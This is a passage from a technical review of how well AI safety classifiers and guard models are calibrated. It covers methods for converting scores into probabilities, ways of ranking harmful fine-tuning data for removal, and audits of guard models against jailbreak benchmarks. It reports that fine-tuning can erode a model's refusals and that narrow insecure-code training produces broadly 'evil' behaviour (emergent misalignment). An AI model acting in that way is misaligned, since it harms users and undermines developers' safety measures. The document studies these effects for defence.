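The bound then holds with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 labelled cases, the first of these terms is 4.1, which makes the bound uninformative because a squared error can't exceed 1. The term falls below 1 at about 227,000 cases. To bring the bound below 0.0099, the flat forecast's squared error at a base rate of 1 per cent, a developer would need more than 4 billion labelled messages, even with a perfect ranking.

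The theorem still shows that the sampling error eventually disappears, and Narasimhan and Agarwal's experiments suggest that far fewer cases can be enough. They trained ranking models on a third of a spam dataset with 4,601 examples and a third of an advertising dataset with 3,279. They then discarded that data and recalibrated the rankings on samples from another third. With small samples, this gave more accurate probabilities than training a new logistic regression on the same cases, but with larger samples the quality of the old ranking became the limit and the new model did better. The largest recalibration sample had about 1,500 cases, and the first sampling term is above 9 at that size.

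A more recent result concerns calibration alone. In *An analysis of binary isotonic regression*, Rossellini, Barber and colleagues (2026) prove that the ECE of isotonic regression on new cases shrinks towards zero as the labelled sample grows, whatever the population. They believe this is the first useful guarantee of its kind. The proof relies on the fact that isotonic regression can produce at most about 0.88·n^(2/3) different probabilities from n binary labels, so each probability is usually an average over many cases.

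The guaranteed bound on ECE shrinks slowly, like n^(−1/6) if we ignore a logarithmic factor, so halving it takes 64 times as many labels. An earlier result cited by Rossellini and colleagues needs only eight times as many, but assumes that the chance of harm doesn't fluctuate too much with the score. With the constants in the new proof, the bound falls below 1 at 95 per cent confidence only after more than a billion labels. Rossellini and colleagues think the bound is loose for ordinary random samples.

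Platt scaling cannot have such a guarantee without assumptions about the population. It gives different probabilities to different scores, so almost every message may have its own stated probability, and no finite sample can show how often messages at each probability are harmful. Isotonic regression is not necessarily more accurate, because the guarantee covers only agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, which a forecast that gives every message the same probability can also achieve.

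### Certainty from a single case

In the eight-message example, isotonic regression gives a probability of 1 to the message at 0.90 and to every future message that scores at least 0.90, based on only one harmful message. Menon and colleagues warn about this kind of overfitting, which occurs whenever the highest-scoring labelled case is harmful. If half of the messages with such scores are harmful, isotonic regression will give them a probability of 1 in about half of all labelled samples.

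Adding a few more cases to the top block doesn't solve the problem. If the block contains ten harmful messages and no benign ones, the true chance of harm could still be as low as 74 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, since 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05. The block would need 59 harmful messages and no benign ones to raise that lower limit to 95 per cent. Even these limits are optimistic, because the algorithm chose the block after seeing the labels.

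The same thing happens at the bottom of the scale, where most messages score in a rare-harm filter. Suppose a service labels 500 of the 10,000 messages from the three-group example, including 450 from the safest group. One in a thousand messages in that group is harmful, so there is a 64 per cent chance that none of the 450 is. If none is, isotonic regression would give the whole group a probability of 0. The expected harm from its 9,000 messages would then be calculated as zero, however severe the harm, although nine of them are harmful.

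A single harmful message given a probability of 0, or a benign one given a probability of 1, also makes the cross-entropy infinite. To prevent this, Berta, Bach and Jordan use Laplace smoothing, which in its simplest form adds one imaginary harmful case and one imaginary benign case to each block. The message at 0.90 would then get ⅔ instead of 1. A block of 450 benign messages would get 1/452, or 0.22 per cent, which is about twice the true rate but keeps the cross-entropy finite if a harmful message later falls in that block.

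Venn–Abers calibration deals with the problem by fitting isotonic regression twice for each new message, once with the message labelled benign and once with it labelled harmful. A new message with a score of 0.95 gets a fitted probability of 1 if it is labelled harmful, but 0.6 if it is labelled benign, because it then merges with the message at 0.90 and then with the block below. The gap between the two results shows how much the estimate depends on a single label. The calibration guarantee applies to the pair of results, although a service usually combines them into one number.

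### Which method works best?

On real datasets, smooth functions with few parameters have the best record of turning scores into probabilities. *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments on tabular and image data, judging each by how much it improved the Brier score on new cases. ECE would have favoured methods that sort scores into bands, even when those methods discard useful differences between cases.

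For two-class problems, the best methods on average were Platt scaling of the log-odds and two close relatives: quadratic scaling, which adds a squared term, and beta calibration, which gives separate weights to the logarithms of the predicted probabilities of harm and no harm. Isotonic regression did less well than a variant that joins its steps with straight lines. For older kinds of models on tabular data, no method consistently improved on leaving the probabilities alone, and banding made them worse. Applying Platt scaling directly to the probabilities, as the software library scikit-learn does, instead of to their log-odds also made them worse. On images, where the original probabilities were worse, recalibration helped much more.

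The size of the labelled sample also affects the choice. *Structured Matrix Scaling for Multi-Class Calibration* (2025) compared functions with one, two or three parameters on 104 two-class datasets. They performed about equally well when labelled cases were few, and the quadratic function did better when there were more. *CalArena* tested no language models, so its ranking of methods may not hold for guard models or probes.

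### Is calibration the easy part?

In *The Manokhin Probability Matrix*, Manokhin (2026) argues that discrimination is hard to achieve and calibration is easy to fix, which implies choosing a model for its ranking and recalibrating it afterwards. The data come from *Classifier Calibration at Scale*, in which Manokhin and Grønhaug (2026) trained 21 kinds of classifier on 30 two-class tabular datasets, with five train-test splits each, and held back part of the training data for recalibration.

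Manokhin measures miscalibration by the absolute value of Spiegelhalter's Z, a test statistic that is usually below 1.96 for a calibrated model. Here are the results of Venn–Abers calibration for three models that all combine many small decision trees:

| Model | Mean absolute Z before | Change in Z | Change in log score | Change in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 8.70 | −85.6% | −12.6% | −0.6% |
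| LightGBM | 5.61 | −77.2% | −6.5% | −0.7% |
| CatBoost | 1.88 | −32.4% | +2.1% | −0.6% |

A lower log score is better. (Another table in the paper gives the improvement for XGBoost as 10.8 per cent.) The two badly calibrated models improved a lot and lost little of their ranking quality, which supports Manokhin's advice. CatBoost was already fairly well calibrated, and its log score got worse. Manokhin and Grønhaug caution that holding back cases for recalibration leaves less data for training, so the recalibration method may not have caused all of these changes.

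Averaged over all their classifiers and datasets, Venn–Abers and beta calibration each improved the log score by 14 per cent, but Platt scaling improved it in only about half of cases. Isotonic regression made the average log score slightly worse but improved the average Brier score by 3.7 per cent. Overconfident probabilities near 0 and 1 would explain this, because the log score's penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit.

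Manokhin states that no non-decreasing function can change AUROC, but the proof overlooks ties, which raised AUROC in the eight-message example. The underlying idea does hold for refinement loss. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues explain that no function of the scores can reduce this loss in the population, because a function can't separate cases that the model gave the same score.

The evidence that calibration can be fixed is also limited. Manokhin acknowledges that Z mainly compares the average stated probability with the overall rate of events, so it can miss a model that is too confident at one end of the scale and not confident enough in the middle. The datasets had about 500 to 50,000 rows, and the labelled cases came from the same population as the test cases. A safety filter's traffic, by contrast, can change after recalibration, and harmful cases may be scarce. If 1 message in 10,000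 is harmful, labelling 50,000 random messages would yield about five harmful ones from which to estimate the upper end of the scale.

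## What happens when training data are selected by rank?

Ranking training examples by estimated harm determines which ones a developer removes first, but not how many to remove. Researchers usually choose that number by convention, such as the top 30 examples or the top 20 per cent. Similarly, if developers train a safety classifier on a sample with extra harmful cases, its probabilities reflect the rate of harm in that sample rather than in the traffic it will process.

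Developers filter data because fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, can weaken the model's refusals even when no example looks harmful. The usual method is to score each example by how much it would contribute to unsafe behaviour, remove the K examples with the highest scores and train on the rest. If researchers know which examples are unsafe, they can judge the method by its AUPRC, which measures how well the scores rank unsafe examples above safe ones. They can also measure the retrained model's attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that it answers harmfully.

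### Scoring an example by its effect

Training on an example moves a model's weights in a particular direction, given by the gradient of the loss. If that direction resembles the one produced by known unsafe answers, the example may make the model less safe. Influence functions refine this idea. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, write the influence of a training example z on a behaviour φ as

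influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z, ∇φ is the gradient of the behaviour, and H is a matrix that describes the curvature of the training loss. The formula gives the rate at which φ changes as z gets more weight in training. Removing one of n equally weighted examples should therefore change φ by about −influence/n. In principle, a developer with accurate influence scores could set a cutoff by adding up these changes and removing examples until the predicted total reached a target.

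In practice, H is expensive to handle for a large model, and the cheaper scores lose this interpretation. Kowal and colleagues start by replacing a single test answer with a concept, such as "evil", represented by a direction v in the model's activations. They then show that two simplifications of the formula lead to roughly this score:

v · (activation on the training answer − activation on the model's own answer)

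Dropping the model's own answer leaves an even simpler score, called Vector Filter. It took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while the full method took 1,170 seconds, not including the time to invert H.

*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same difference, but measures it along a direction for compliance. To find this direction, it takes 100 harmful prompts, each with one answer that complies and one that refuses, and subtracts the average activation for the refusals from the average for the compliant answers. A training example scores high if its answer lies further along this direction than the model's usual answer would.

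The choice of unsafe examples to compare with also matters. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* points out that an unsafe text contains many neutral words, which blur its average representation. Its method reduces the effect of these words before comparing texts, and it reports significant improvements in finding jailbreak examples and gender bias. The method improves the ranking but doesn't provide a cutoff.

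### Two perfect rankings

Suppose two datasets each contain 100,000 examples. One has 200 unsafe examples and the other has 2. A scoring method ranks every unsafe example above every safe one in both, so AP is 1 in both. Here is what happens with different cutoffs:

| Examples removed | Dataset with 200 unsafe | Dataset with 2 unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 198 unsafe examples remain | Every unsafe example removed, no good ones lost |
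| Top 100 | 100 unsafe examples remain | 98 good examples lost |
| Top 200 | Every unsafe example removed, no good ones lost | 198 good examples lost |
| Top 20 per cent | 19,800 good examples lost | 19,998 good examples lost |

If the ranking is perfect, the best cutoff is the number of unsafe examples, which is the base rate times the size of the dataset. AP would be 1 whatever that number was, so the developer can't use it to find the cutoff. With an imperfect ranking, the developer would also need to know how quickly the share of unsafe examples falls as rank gets lower.

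### When a better ranking gives a less safe model

In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested both the ranking and the retrained model. They mixed 10,000 ordinary conversations with fewer than 100 unsafe examples from one of three sources, ranked the mixture with several methods, removed the top 30 examples and retrained. A language model graded the retrained model's answers from 1 to 5, and they counted an attack as successful only if the answer got a 5.

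LESS, one of the methods tested, ranks training examples by comparing gradients. On Pythia-1b, a small model, with 70 unsafe examples from JailbreakBench, it had an AUPRC of 1.000. Filtering removed the 30 top-ranked examples, all of which must have been unsafe, because a single benign one among them would have lowered AP to 0.988 or less. But 40 unsafe examples remained. The attack success rate was 38.7 per cent without filtering, 42.0 per cent after filtering, and 33.3 per cent after training with no unsafe examples.

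The results for the larger Llama 3.1 8B model are stranger. Rep-Sim, a simpler method that compares the model's internal representations of two texts, ranked the unsafe examples far better than LESS did. But removing the top 30 examples chosen by LESS gave the safer model every time:

| Source of unsafe examples | AUPRC, Rep-Sim | AUPRC, LESS | Attack success, no filtering | After Rep-Sim | After LESS | No unsafe examples |
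|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.989 | 0.499 | 40.7% | 29.3% | 22.7% | 32.0% |
| XSTest | 0.999 | 0.615 | 86.0% | 80.0% | 72.0% | 62.0% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.980 | 0.767 | 60.0% | 74.0% | 55.3% | 56.0% |

One explanation is that some unsafe examples do more damage than others. AUPRC counts them all equally, while LESS is designed to find those with the largest effect on the model's weights. LESS may also have removed examples that were labelled benign but made the model less safe.

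Chance could also explain these results. The percentages are consistent with a test of 30 prompts answered five times each (10 prompts for XSTest), so the rise from 38.7 to 42.0 per cent on Pythia-1b would be 5 answers out of 150. Removing 30 of the 97 ToxicChat examples also appears to have worked better than removing all 97, which is hard to explain except by noise or by harm from the benign data. The results make AUPRC look like a poor substitute for testing the retrained model, though they don't show that a worse ranking is better.

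Kowal and colleagues found clearer evidence that some unsafe examples matter more than others. They fine-tuned models on datasets in which half the examples were bad in some narrow way, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice. Training on such data can make a model behave badly on unrelated topics, an effect called emergent misalignment. A language model scored the results for "evil" from 0 to 100. The score was near 1 after training on the whole insecure-code dataset, but about ten times as high after training on only the most influential examples.

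A ranking can also fail when the data contain good examples that resemble bad ones. Jiao and colleagues added 100 refusals of harmful requests to the JailbreakBench mixture. A developer would want to keep these because they show the model what to do. This addition lowered the AUPRC of LESS on Pythia-1b from 1.000 to 0.484. Ranking the 70 unsafe examples and the 100 refusals at the top in random order would give about 0.43, so LESS barely separated the unsafe examples from the refusals. The AUPRC of WildGuard, a guard model that classifies the text itself, fell only from 0.989 to 0.972.

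### Why 20 per cent?

Zhang and colleagues tested DataShield mainly at the two ends of its ranking. They fine-tuned Llama 3 on sets of 1,000 examples from Dolly, a dataset of ordinary instructions and answers, and measured attack success on a set of harmful requests called DirectHarm4. The success rate was 12.75 per cent before fine-tuning. It rose to 91 per cent after fine-tuning on the highest-scoring examples and to 37 per cent with a random set, but fell to 2 per cent with the lowest-scoring examples.

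This is strong evidence that the order is meaningful, but a developer who wants to keep most of the data needs to know what happens in between. For that test, Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each of two datasets and removed the top 20 per cent, a share they adopted from earlier work. The attack success rates on DirectHarm4 were:

| Model and data | Original model | No filtering | Top 20% removed |
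|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 14.25% |
| Llama 3, Dolly | 12.75% | 79.00% | 60.00% |
| Llama 3.1, Alpaca | 11.00% | 61.75% | 32.50% |
| Llama 3.1, Dolly | 11.00% | 80.50% | 47.00% |
| Qwen2.5, Alpaca | 9.50% | 61.75% | 26.75% |
| Qwen2.5, Dolly | 9.50% | 78.50% | 51.25% |

For Llama 3, the same 20 per cent cut reversed 86 per cent of the damage from Alpaca but only 29 per cent from Dolly. All six filtered models were safer than the unfiltered ones and less safe than the original model. Testing the cut on Alpaca would have given a developer no reason to expect a 60 per cent attack success rate on Dolly.

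Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, also removed 20 per cent, but from a much larger dataset. They scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning collection, by how similar their gradients were to those of unsafe answers, and removed the highest-scoring fifth, about 188,000 examples. The success rate of an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to each request fell from 47.7 to 37 per cent for a small Qwen model, from 38 to 30 per cent for a Llama model and from 48 to 41 per cent for an Olmo model. Performance on other tasks mostly held up.

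Reddy and colleagues say they left H out of their score because they use the score only to rank examples, and so don't need calibrated estimates of influence. They are right that they don't need calibrated estimates, since a fixed 20 per cent cut depends only on the order. But H⁻¹ stretches some directions more than others, so leaving it out can change the order as well as the scale. The better argument for leaving it out is that the filtered data produced safer models.

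The paper's only direct test of the ranking used different data. It compared 6,000 examples of insecure code with 6,000 matched examples of secure code to see which had gradients closer to those of harmful answers from a model trained on the insecure code. AUROC was 0.865 for a Mistral model but only 0.604 for a Qwen model. Neither figure helps estimate how many of the 188,000 examples removed from Tulu 3 were harmful.

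A developer who can retrain several times can choose the cutoff by trying several values of K and testing each model, which requires no probabilities. Kowal and colleagues did this with OASST1, a collection of human-written conversations in which 2 to 3 per cent of the data are toxic. Before fine-tuning, their model scored about 0.5 for evil and 38 for following instructions. Training on the whole English part of the collection raised these scores to 2.3 and 67. Training on the 5 per cent that Vector Filter ranked safest gave an evil score of 0.8 and the same instruction-following score of 67.

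The best cutoff tested removed 95 per cent of the data, far more than the toxic share, so even a perfect count of toxic examples wouldn't have led to it. Some of the benefit may have come from training on less data, because evil scores rose with the amount of data in these experiments. The best cutoff also depends on the model, the dataset and the tests, so a developer would have to search again after changing any of them.

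### Removing everything above a score

A filter can instead use an absolute threshold and remove every example that scores above it. In the two datasets of 100,000, a threshold that separates the safe examples from the unsafe ones would remove 200 from one and 2 from the other. This works only if a given score means the same thing in both datasets.

An absolute threshold is a natural choice for pretraining data, the huge collection of text from which a model first learns, because the amount of harmful text varies widely between sources. Suppose 1,000 of a million documents are harmful, and a developer is considering two thresholds:

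| Threshold | TPR | FPR | Harmful documents left | Good documents lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 0.90 | 0.01 | 100 | 9,990 |
| Loose | 0.98 | 0.05 | 20 | 49,950 |

The loose threshold removes 80 more harmful documents but also 39,960 more good ones, or about 500 good documents for each harmful one. The loose threshold is worthwhile if leaving in a harmful document is more than 500 times as bad as losing a good one. Setting the threshold for a filter on live traffic requires the same comparison.

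The average loss can be misleading, because the good documents that a filter removes are rarely a random sample. If the filter is meant to catch dangerous biology and the collection has 5,000 ordinary virology papers, all of them could be among the 9,990 good documents removed. Losing 1 per cent of the good text could therefore mean losing everything the collection had on one subject.

A fixed threshold doesn't determine how many harmful documents remain either. If another million documents included 10,000 harmful ones, the strict threshold would leave 1,000 instead of 100. The developer has to check documents below the threshold to find out how many remain.

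Researchers sometimes grade examples on an absolute scale but use the grades only to rank them. Reddy and colleagues compared their gradient method with a language model that graded each Tulu 3 example from 0 to 5 for safety, using a detailed rubric. To match the number of examples their own method removed, they cut the worst-scoring 20 per cent, about 188,000 examples. This removed between 15.4 and 15.6 per cent of each of three sets of maths problems, which seems a lot for a safety filter. The quota may be responsible, because if fewer than 188,000 examples had poor grades, some with good grades had to be removed to fill it. A rule such as "remove everything graded 2 or lower" might have removed far fewer, although it would have made the comparison with the gradient method less even.

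### Correcting for extra harmful cases

Selection causes a different problem when the data are used to train a safety classifier. Harmful messages are rare, so developers often add enough of them to make up half the sample. A classifier trained with cross-entropy then learns the chance of harm in a population where half the messages are harmful.

The correction follows from the same rule as the slope of the ROC curve: the odds of harm are the likelihood ratio times the base-rate odds. If harmful messages look the same in training and in use, and so do benign ones, the likelihood ratio doesn't change. Let π′ be the base rate in the training sample and π the base rate in use. Then

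odds in use = odds from the classifier × [π/(1 − π)] / [π′/(1 − π′)]

Suppose the classifier was trained on a balanced sample and gives a message a score of 0.80, but only 1 per cent of real messages are harmful. The score corresponds to odds of 4. The odds of harm are 1 in the training sample and 1/99 among real messages, so the corrected odds are 4/99, which is a probability of 4/103, or about 3.9 per cent.

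Counting messages gives the same answer. Suppose the training sample has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 benign messages, and 40 of the harmful ones (4 per cent) and 10 of the benign ones (1 per cent) score 0.80. Among 10,000 real messages, 100 are harmful and 9,900 are benign, so about 4 harmful and 99 benign messages will score 0.80.

| Score learned at 50% harmful | Chance of harm where 1% are harmful |
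|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0% |
| 0.80 | 3.9% |
| 0.95 | 16% |
| 0.99 | 50% |
| 0.999 | 91% |

The correction doesn't change the order of the messages, so AUROC is the same whether or not anyone has made it. The correction also carries over any errors already in the scores. If only 70 per cent of the training messages scored at 0.80 were harmful, the correct probability is 2.3 per cent, not 3.9.

### When the extra cases are different

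The correction fails if selection changes which harmful messages appear, as well as how many. Suppose 80 per cent of real harmful messages are subtle and 20 per cent blatant. A developer collects examples from public lists of attacks, where the proportions are reversed. Among benign messages, 10 per cent look like the subtle attacks and 0.1 per cent look like the blatant ones.

In a balanced training sample, the odds that a subtle-looking message is harmful are 0.20/0.10, or 2. Correcting for a base rate of 1 per cent gives a 2.0 per cent chance of harm. But the true odds are (0.80/0.10) × 1/99, which gives a 7.5 per cent chance.

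| Message looks | Learned score | After correction | True chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle | 0.67 | 2.0% | 7.5% |
| Blatant | 0.999 | 89% | 67% |

The corrected probabilities are too low for subtle messages and too high for blatant ones, so no single multiplier on the odds can fix both. The developer needs labelled harmful messages from real traffic, or at least a good estimate of how common each kind of attack is. Choosing many unusual benign messages, such as refusals or medical questions, causes the same problem because it makes them seem more common among benign traffic than they are.

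### Labelling only the high scores

Developers often find harmful messages by having people review the ones an existing filter scores highest. This selects messages by their content rather than their label, so the base-rate correction no longer applies, and using it anyway can distort probabilities that were already well calibrated.

The earlier example of 10,000 messages shows why. It had 100 messages with a 50 per cent chance of harm, 900 with a 5 per cent chance and 9,000 with a 0.1 per cent chance. Suppose reviewers label only the top 1,000. They find 95 harmful messages, a rate of 9.5 per cent, while the rate in all traffic is 1.04 per cent. A new classifier trained on these labels can still learn the correct 5 per cent for the middle group, because the reviewers labelled every message in it. Adjusting the classifier's estimates for the lower rate in all traffic would wrongly cut that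 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

The new classifier has no labels for the other 9,000 messages, so its probabilities for them are guesses based on messages that looked more dangerous. Treating the 9,000 as benign would be worse, because it would train the classifier to repeat the old filter's misses.

Reviewing only high scores also distorts measurements of the old filter. Suppose it flags just the top 100 messages:

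| | Among the 1,000 labelled messages | Among all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages | 95 | 104 |
| TPR | 53% | 48% |
| FPR | 5.5% | 0.5% |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.93 |

The filter looks slightly better at catching harm than it is, but much worse at avoiding false alarms and at ranking. AUROC falls because the reviewers never saw the thousands of easy benign messages at the bottom of the list.

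The reviewers' estimate of the TPR could be much further off. Suppose the traffic also contains a new kind of attack that the filter doesn't recognise, and 96 messages in the lowest group that seemed benign are in fact harmful. There are now 200 harmful messages in total, and the filter's true TPR is 25 per cent. The reviewers would have the same labels as before, so they would still calculate 53 per cent. If the developer retrains the filter on those labels, the new version will have no examples of the attack to learn from and may also give it low scores.

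To break this cycle, the developer can label a random sample of low-scoring messages and give them more weight in training. If reviewers label all of the top 1,000 and a random 900 of the other 9,000, each of the 900 should count ten times. The weighted training set then represents all the traffic, and a classifier trained on it needs no base-rate correction. But if only 9 of the 9,000 are harmful, the 900 will contain about one on average, and there is a 39 per cent chance that they will contain none.

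## How well calibrated are current safety classifiers?

Most safety classifiers that researchers have tested are poorly calibrated, usually because they are overconfident. Their average ECEs mostly fall between 0.08 and 0.30. Recalibration can reduce this error a lot when the labelled cases used for it resemble the test cases. But a low ECE doesn't make a classifier useful. One of the better-calibrated models in a 2026 comparison missed more than half of the harmful items.

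### The first audit of guard models

*On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) provided the first systematic evidence, testing nine guard models on twelve benchmarks. These guards answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe". Liu and colleagues rescaled the probabilities each guard gave to the two possible words so that they added up to 1, then calculated ECE from the guard's confidence in its chosen label.

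Average ECEs ranged from 0.144 to 0.285 for user prompts and from 0.114 to 0.280 for chatbot replies. On one benchmark, most predictions from Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had a confidence above 90 per cent. Liu and colleagues describe six of the nine guards as overconfident. The other three, MD-Judge and two versions of Aegis Guard, were also miscalibrated.

The averages for prompts need some care, because two of the seven benchmarks contain only harmful prompts. On those, ECE mostly measures how many prompts a guard misses, and a guard that gave everything a 100 per cent chance of harm would have an ECE of zero. Leaving these two benchmarks out changes the order of the guards and removes most of the differences between them:

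| Guard | Average ECE, seven prompt benchmarks | Without the two harmful-only benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 0.144 | 0.181 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.161 | 0.192 |
| Aegis Guard, permissive | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Aegis Guard, defensive | 0.227 | 0.197 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.229 | 0.207 |
| Llama Guard | 0.285 | 0.197 |

The same two harmful-only benchmarks make one of the remedies that Liu and colleagues tried look better than it otherwise would. Contextual calibration gives the guard an empty input, such as a single space, treats any preference for one label as bias, and divides it out of the guard's other predictions. It needs no labelled cases. Llama Guard 2 gives a space a 98.9 per cent chance of being safe, so the correction pushes all its probabilities towards "unsafe". This lowered its average ECE from 0.229 to 0.200 across all the benchmarks, but raised it from 0.207 to 0.220 when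 the two harmful-only benchmarks were excluded.

Jailbreaks made the guards' probabilities for prompts less well calibrated. On a set of adversarial prompts, ECEs ranged from 0.349 for WildGuard to 0.693. WildGuard had an F1 of 0.928 on the same prompts, and Liu and colleagues use it to warn that a strong classifier can have unreliable probabilities. If both figures are right, though, most of WildGuard's ECE came from underconfidence, not overconfidence. An F1 of 0.928 means that at most 13.4 per cent of its decisions were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the share of wrong decisions, so at least 0.215 of the 0.349 came from confidence that was too low.

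### Six general models on the same items

Many services use a general-purpose language model as a moderator instead of a dedicated guard model. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared both kinds on the same items, about 200 from each of seven safety benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. Hu converted all the labels to either "flag" or "do not flag". Six open-weight general models chose between option A (flag) and option B (do not flag), and Hu used the probability of the chosen letter as the model's confidence.

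Hu then fitted one temperature for each model on half of the items and measured ECE on the other half, repeating this with 20 random splits:

| Model | FPR | Miss rate | ECE | Fitted temperature | ECE after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.186 | 0.087 | 0.126 | 5.9 | 0.038 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.272 | 0.075 | 0.168 | 6.2 | 0.037 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.151 | 0.261 | 0.195 | 8.1 | 0.051 |
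| Mistral-7B | 0.403 | 0.102 | 0.197 | 5.7 | 0.035 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.098 | 0.541 | 0.127 | 2.7 | 0.048 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.848 | 0.077 | 0.368 | 9.0 | 0.118 |

(Hu leaves Qwen2.5-32B out of the official ranking because it ran only once, with different numerical precision on different benchmarks.)

All six models are overconfident. Their log scores (lower is better) ranged from 0.73 to 2.44, all worse than the 0.69 they would have scored by giving every item a probability of 50 per cent. This includes Qwen2.5-32B, which made the right decision 86 per cent of the time.

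Temperature scaling reduced ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decision or the order of the items. Llama's temperature of 9.0 turns a stated probability of 99.9 per cent into 68 per cent. Llama was still the worst calibrated, probably because its main problem is a bias towards flagging, which temperature scaling can't correct. It flagged 85 per cent of benign items, so only 52 per cent of the items it flagged on this balanced test were harmful.

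These improvements depend on having labelled items from the same benchmarks. When Liu and colleagues fitted temperatures on XSTest alone and applied them to the other benchmarks, Llama Guard's ECE fell from 0.205 to 0.094 on XSTest, but its average ECE over all seven prompt benchmarks only fell from 0.285 to 0.263. The average for each of the other five guards changed by 0.007 or less.

### A low ECE and a 54 per cent miss rate

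OLMo has the lowest ECE of the five ranked models, but it misses 54 per cent of harmful items. Both can be true because ECE measures only how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. OLMo classified 68 per cent of items correctly, and with an ECE of 0.127 its average confidence can't have been above 81 per cent. Its confidence was lower than that of the other models.

OLMo's low ECE is also partly due to pooling the benchmarks. When Hu calculated ECE separately for each benchmark, OLMo's values ranged from 0.039 to 0.446 and averaged 0.172, about the same as Gemma's 0.171. Small samples tend to inflate ECE, but the other models' averages were within 0.005 of their pooled values, so OLMo's errors on different benchmarks must have partly cancelled when Hu pooled them.

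Some of OLMo's apparent caution about flagging may come from a bias towards one answer letter. On a benchmark of moral judgements, it flagged 3 per cent of harmless actions and missed 80 per cent of immoral ones. When Hu swapped the letters for the two options, it flagged 73 per cent of harmless actions and missed 2 per cent of immoral ones. Gemma also switched between flagging too little and flagging too much on two of the three benchmarks in this test. A probability read from an answer letter can therefore partly measure bias towards the letter rather than a judgement of harm.

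Hu also tested whether confidence could help decide which items to send to human reviewers. If reviewers took the half of the items about which the model was least confident, the error rate on the other half would be:

| Model | Error rate on all items | Error rate on the more confident half |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.136 | 0.044 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.173 | 0.084 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.205 | 0.084 |
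| Mistral-7B | 0.255 | 0.120 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.322 | 0.247 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.464 | 0.332 |

OLMo gained the least from review, although its ECE was among the lowest. Temperature scaling wouldn't change any of these error rates.

For all six models, the confidence they stated on a scale from 1 to 10 had a lower ECE than the letter probabilities but was worse at ranking correct decisions above errors. The letter probabilities are therefore the better choice for a service that only needs to choose items for review.

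### The best moderator at a given base rate

To choose between moderators, Hu uses a cost formula:

R = (1 − π)·FPR + π·λ·(miss rate)

Here π is the base rate and λ is the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. The formula gives the average cost per item, measured in false alarms. It assumes that a moderator's FPR and miss rate stay the same when the base rate changes. Here are the costs per 1,000 items for three of the models, along with two policies that need no model:

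| Moderator | 5% harmful, λ = 1 | 5% harmful, λ = 10 | 50% harmful, λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 120 | 364 | 2,213 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 181 | 220 | 441 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 262 | 296 | 436 |
| Flag nothing | 50 | 500 | 4,000 |
| Flag everything | 950 | 950 | 500 |

Each of the three models has the lowest cost in one column. OLMo's low FPR matters most when nearly all content is benign, and Gemma's low miss rate matters most when harmful content is common and missing it does serious damage. Hu therefore concludes that no single moderator is best for every service, and prefers OLMo when at most 5 per cent of content is harmful.

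But flagging nothing has a lower expected loss than OLMo in the first column, and OLMo is not the best choice at any base rate or any weighting of misses against false alarms. OLMo has a lower expected loss than Qwen2.5-32B only when λπ/(1 − π) is below 0.194, and flagging nothing has a lower expected loss than OLMo whenever that quantity is below 0.214. If 1 per cent of content is harmful, a miss must be about 20 times as bad as a false alarm before Qwen2.5-32B is better than having no moderator. These figures apply to each model's default threshold. A service with well-calibrated probabilities could move the threshold to suit its own weighting of errors, which might make any of the models worth using.

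### Are dedicated guards better?

Hu also ran four guards on six of the benchmarks, leaving out moral judgements because guards aren't designed for them:

| Moderator | FPR | Miss rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis Guard | 0.187 | 0.167 | 0.076 |
| WildGuard | 0.131 | 0.109 | 0.092 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.048 | 0.345 | 0.155 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.038 | 0.502 | 0.178 |
| Average of six general models | 0.329 | 0.182 | 0.205 |

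All four guards have a lower FPR and ECE than the average for the general models. Llama-3.1-8B exaggerates the difference in ECE by raising that average. Without it, the average is about 0.17, slightly lower than ShieldGemma's ECE. Qwen2.5-32B, at about 0.14, is better calibrated than both ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3. Aegis Guard and WildGuard also benefited from training on data that overlap with two of the benchmarks. In the tests without known overlap, the guards' ECE averages 0.13.

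ShieldGemma's high miss rate partly reflects a difference in policy. Its policy covers four types of harm, while some of the benchmarks include many more. When it passes an item that a benchmark labels harmful, that result may be correct under its own policy.

### Better probabilities with a slightly worse ranking

The clearest contrast between ranking and calibration among guards comes from Lek and colleagues, who compared their own guard, LLaDA-Guard, with twelve others. As mentioned earlier, the largest Qwen3Guard model had a higher AUPRC, but LLaDA-Guard had the best average on all three measures of its probabilities:

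| Guard | AUPRC | ECE | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 0.941 | 0.138 | 0.113 | 0.483 |
| WildGuard 7B | 0.927 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.479 |
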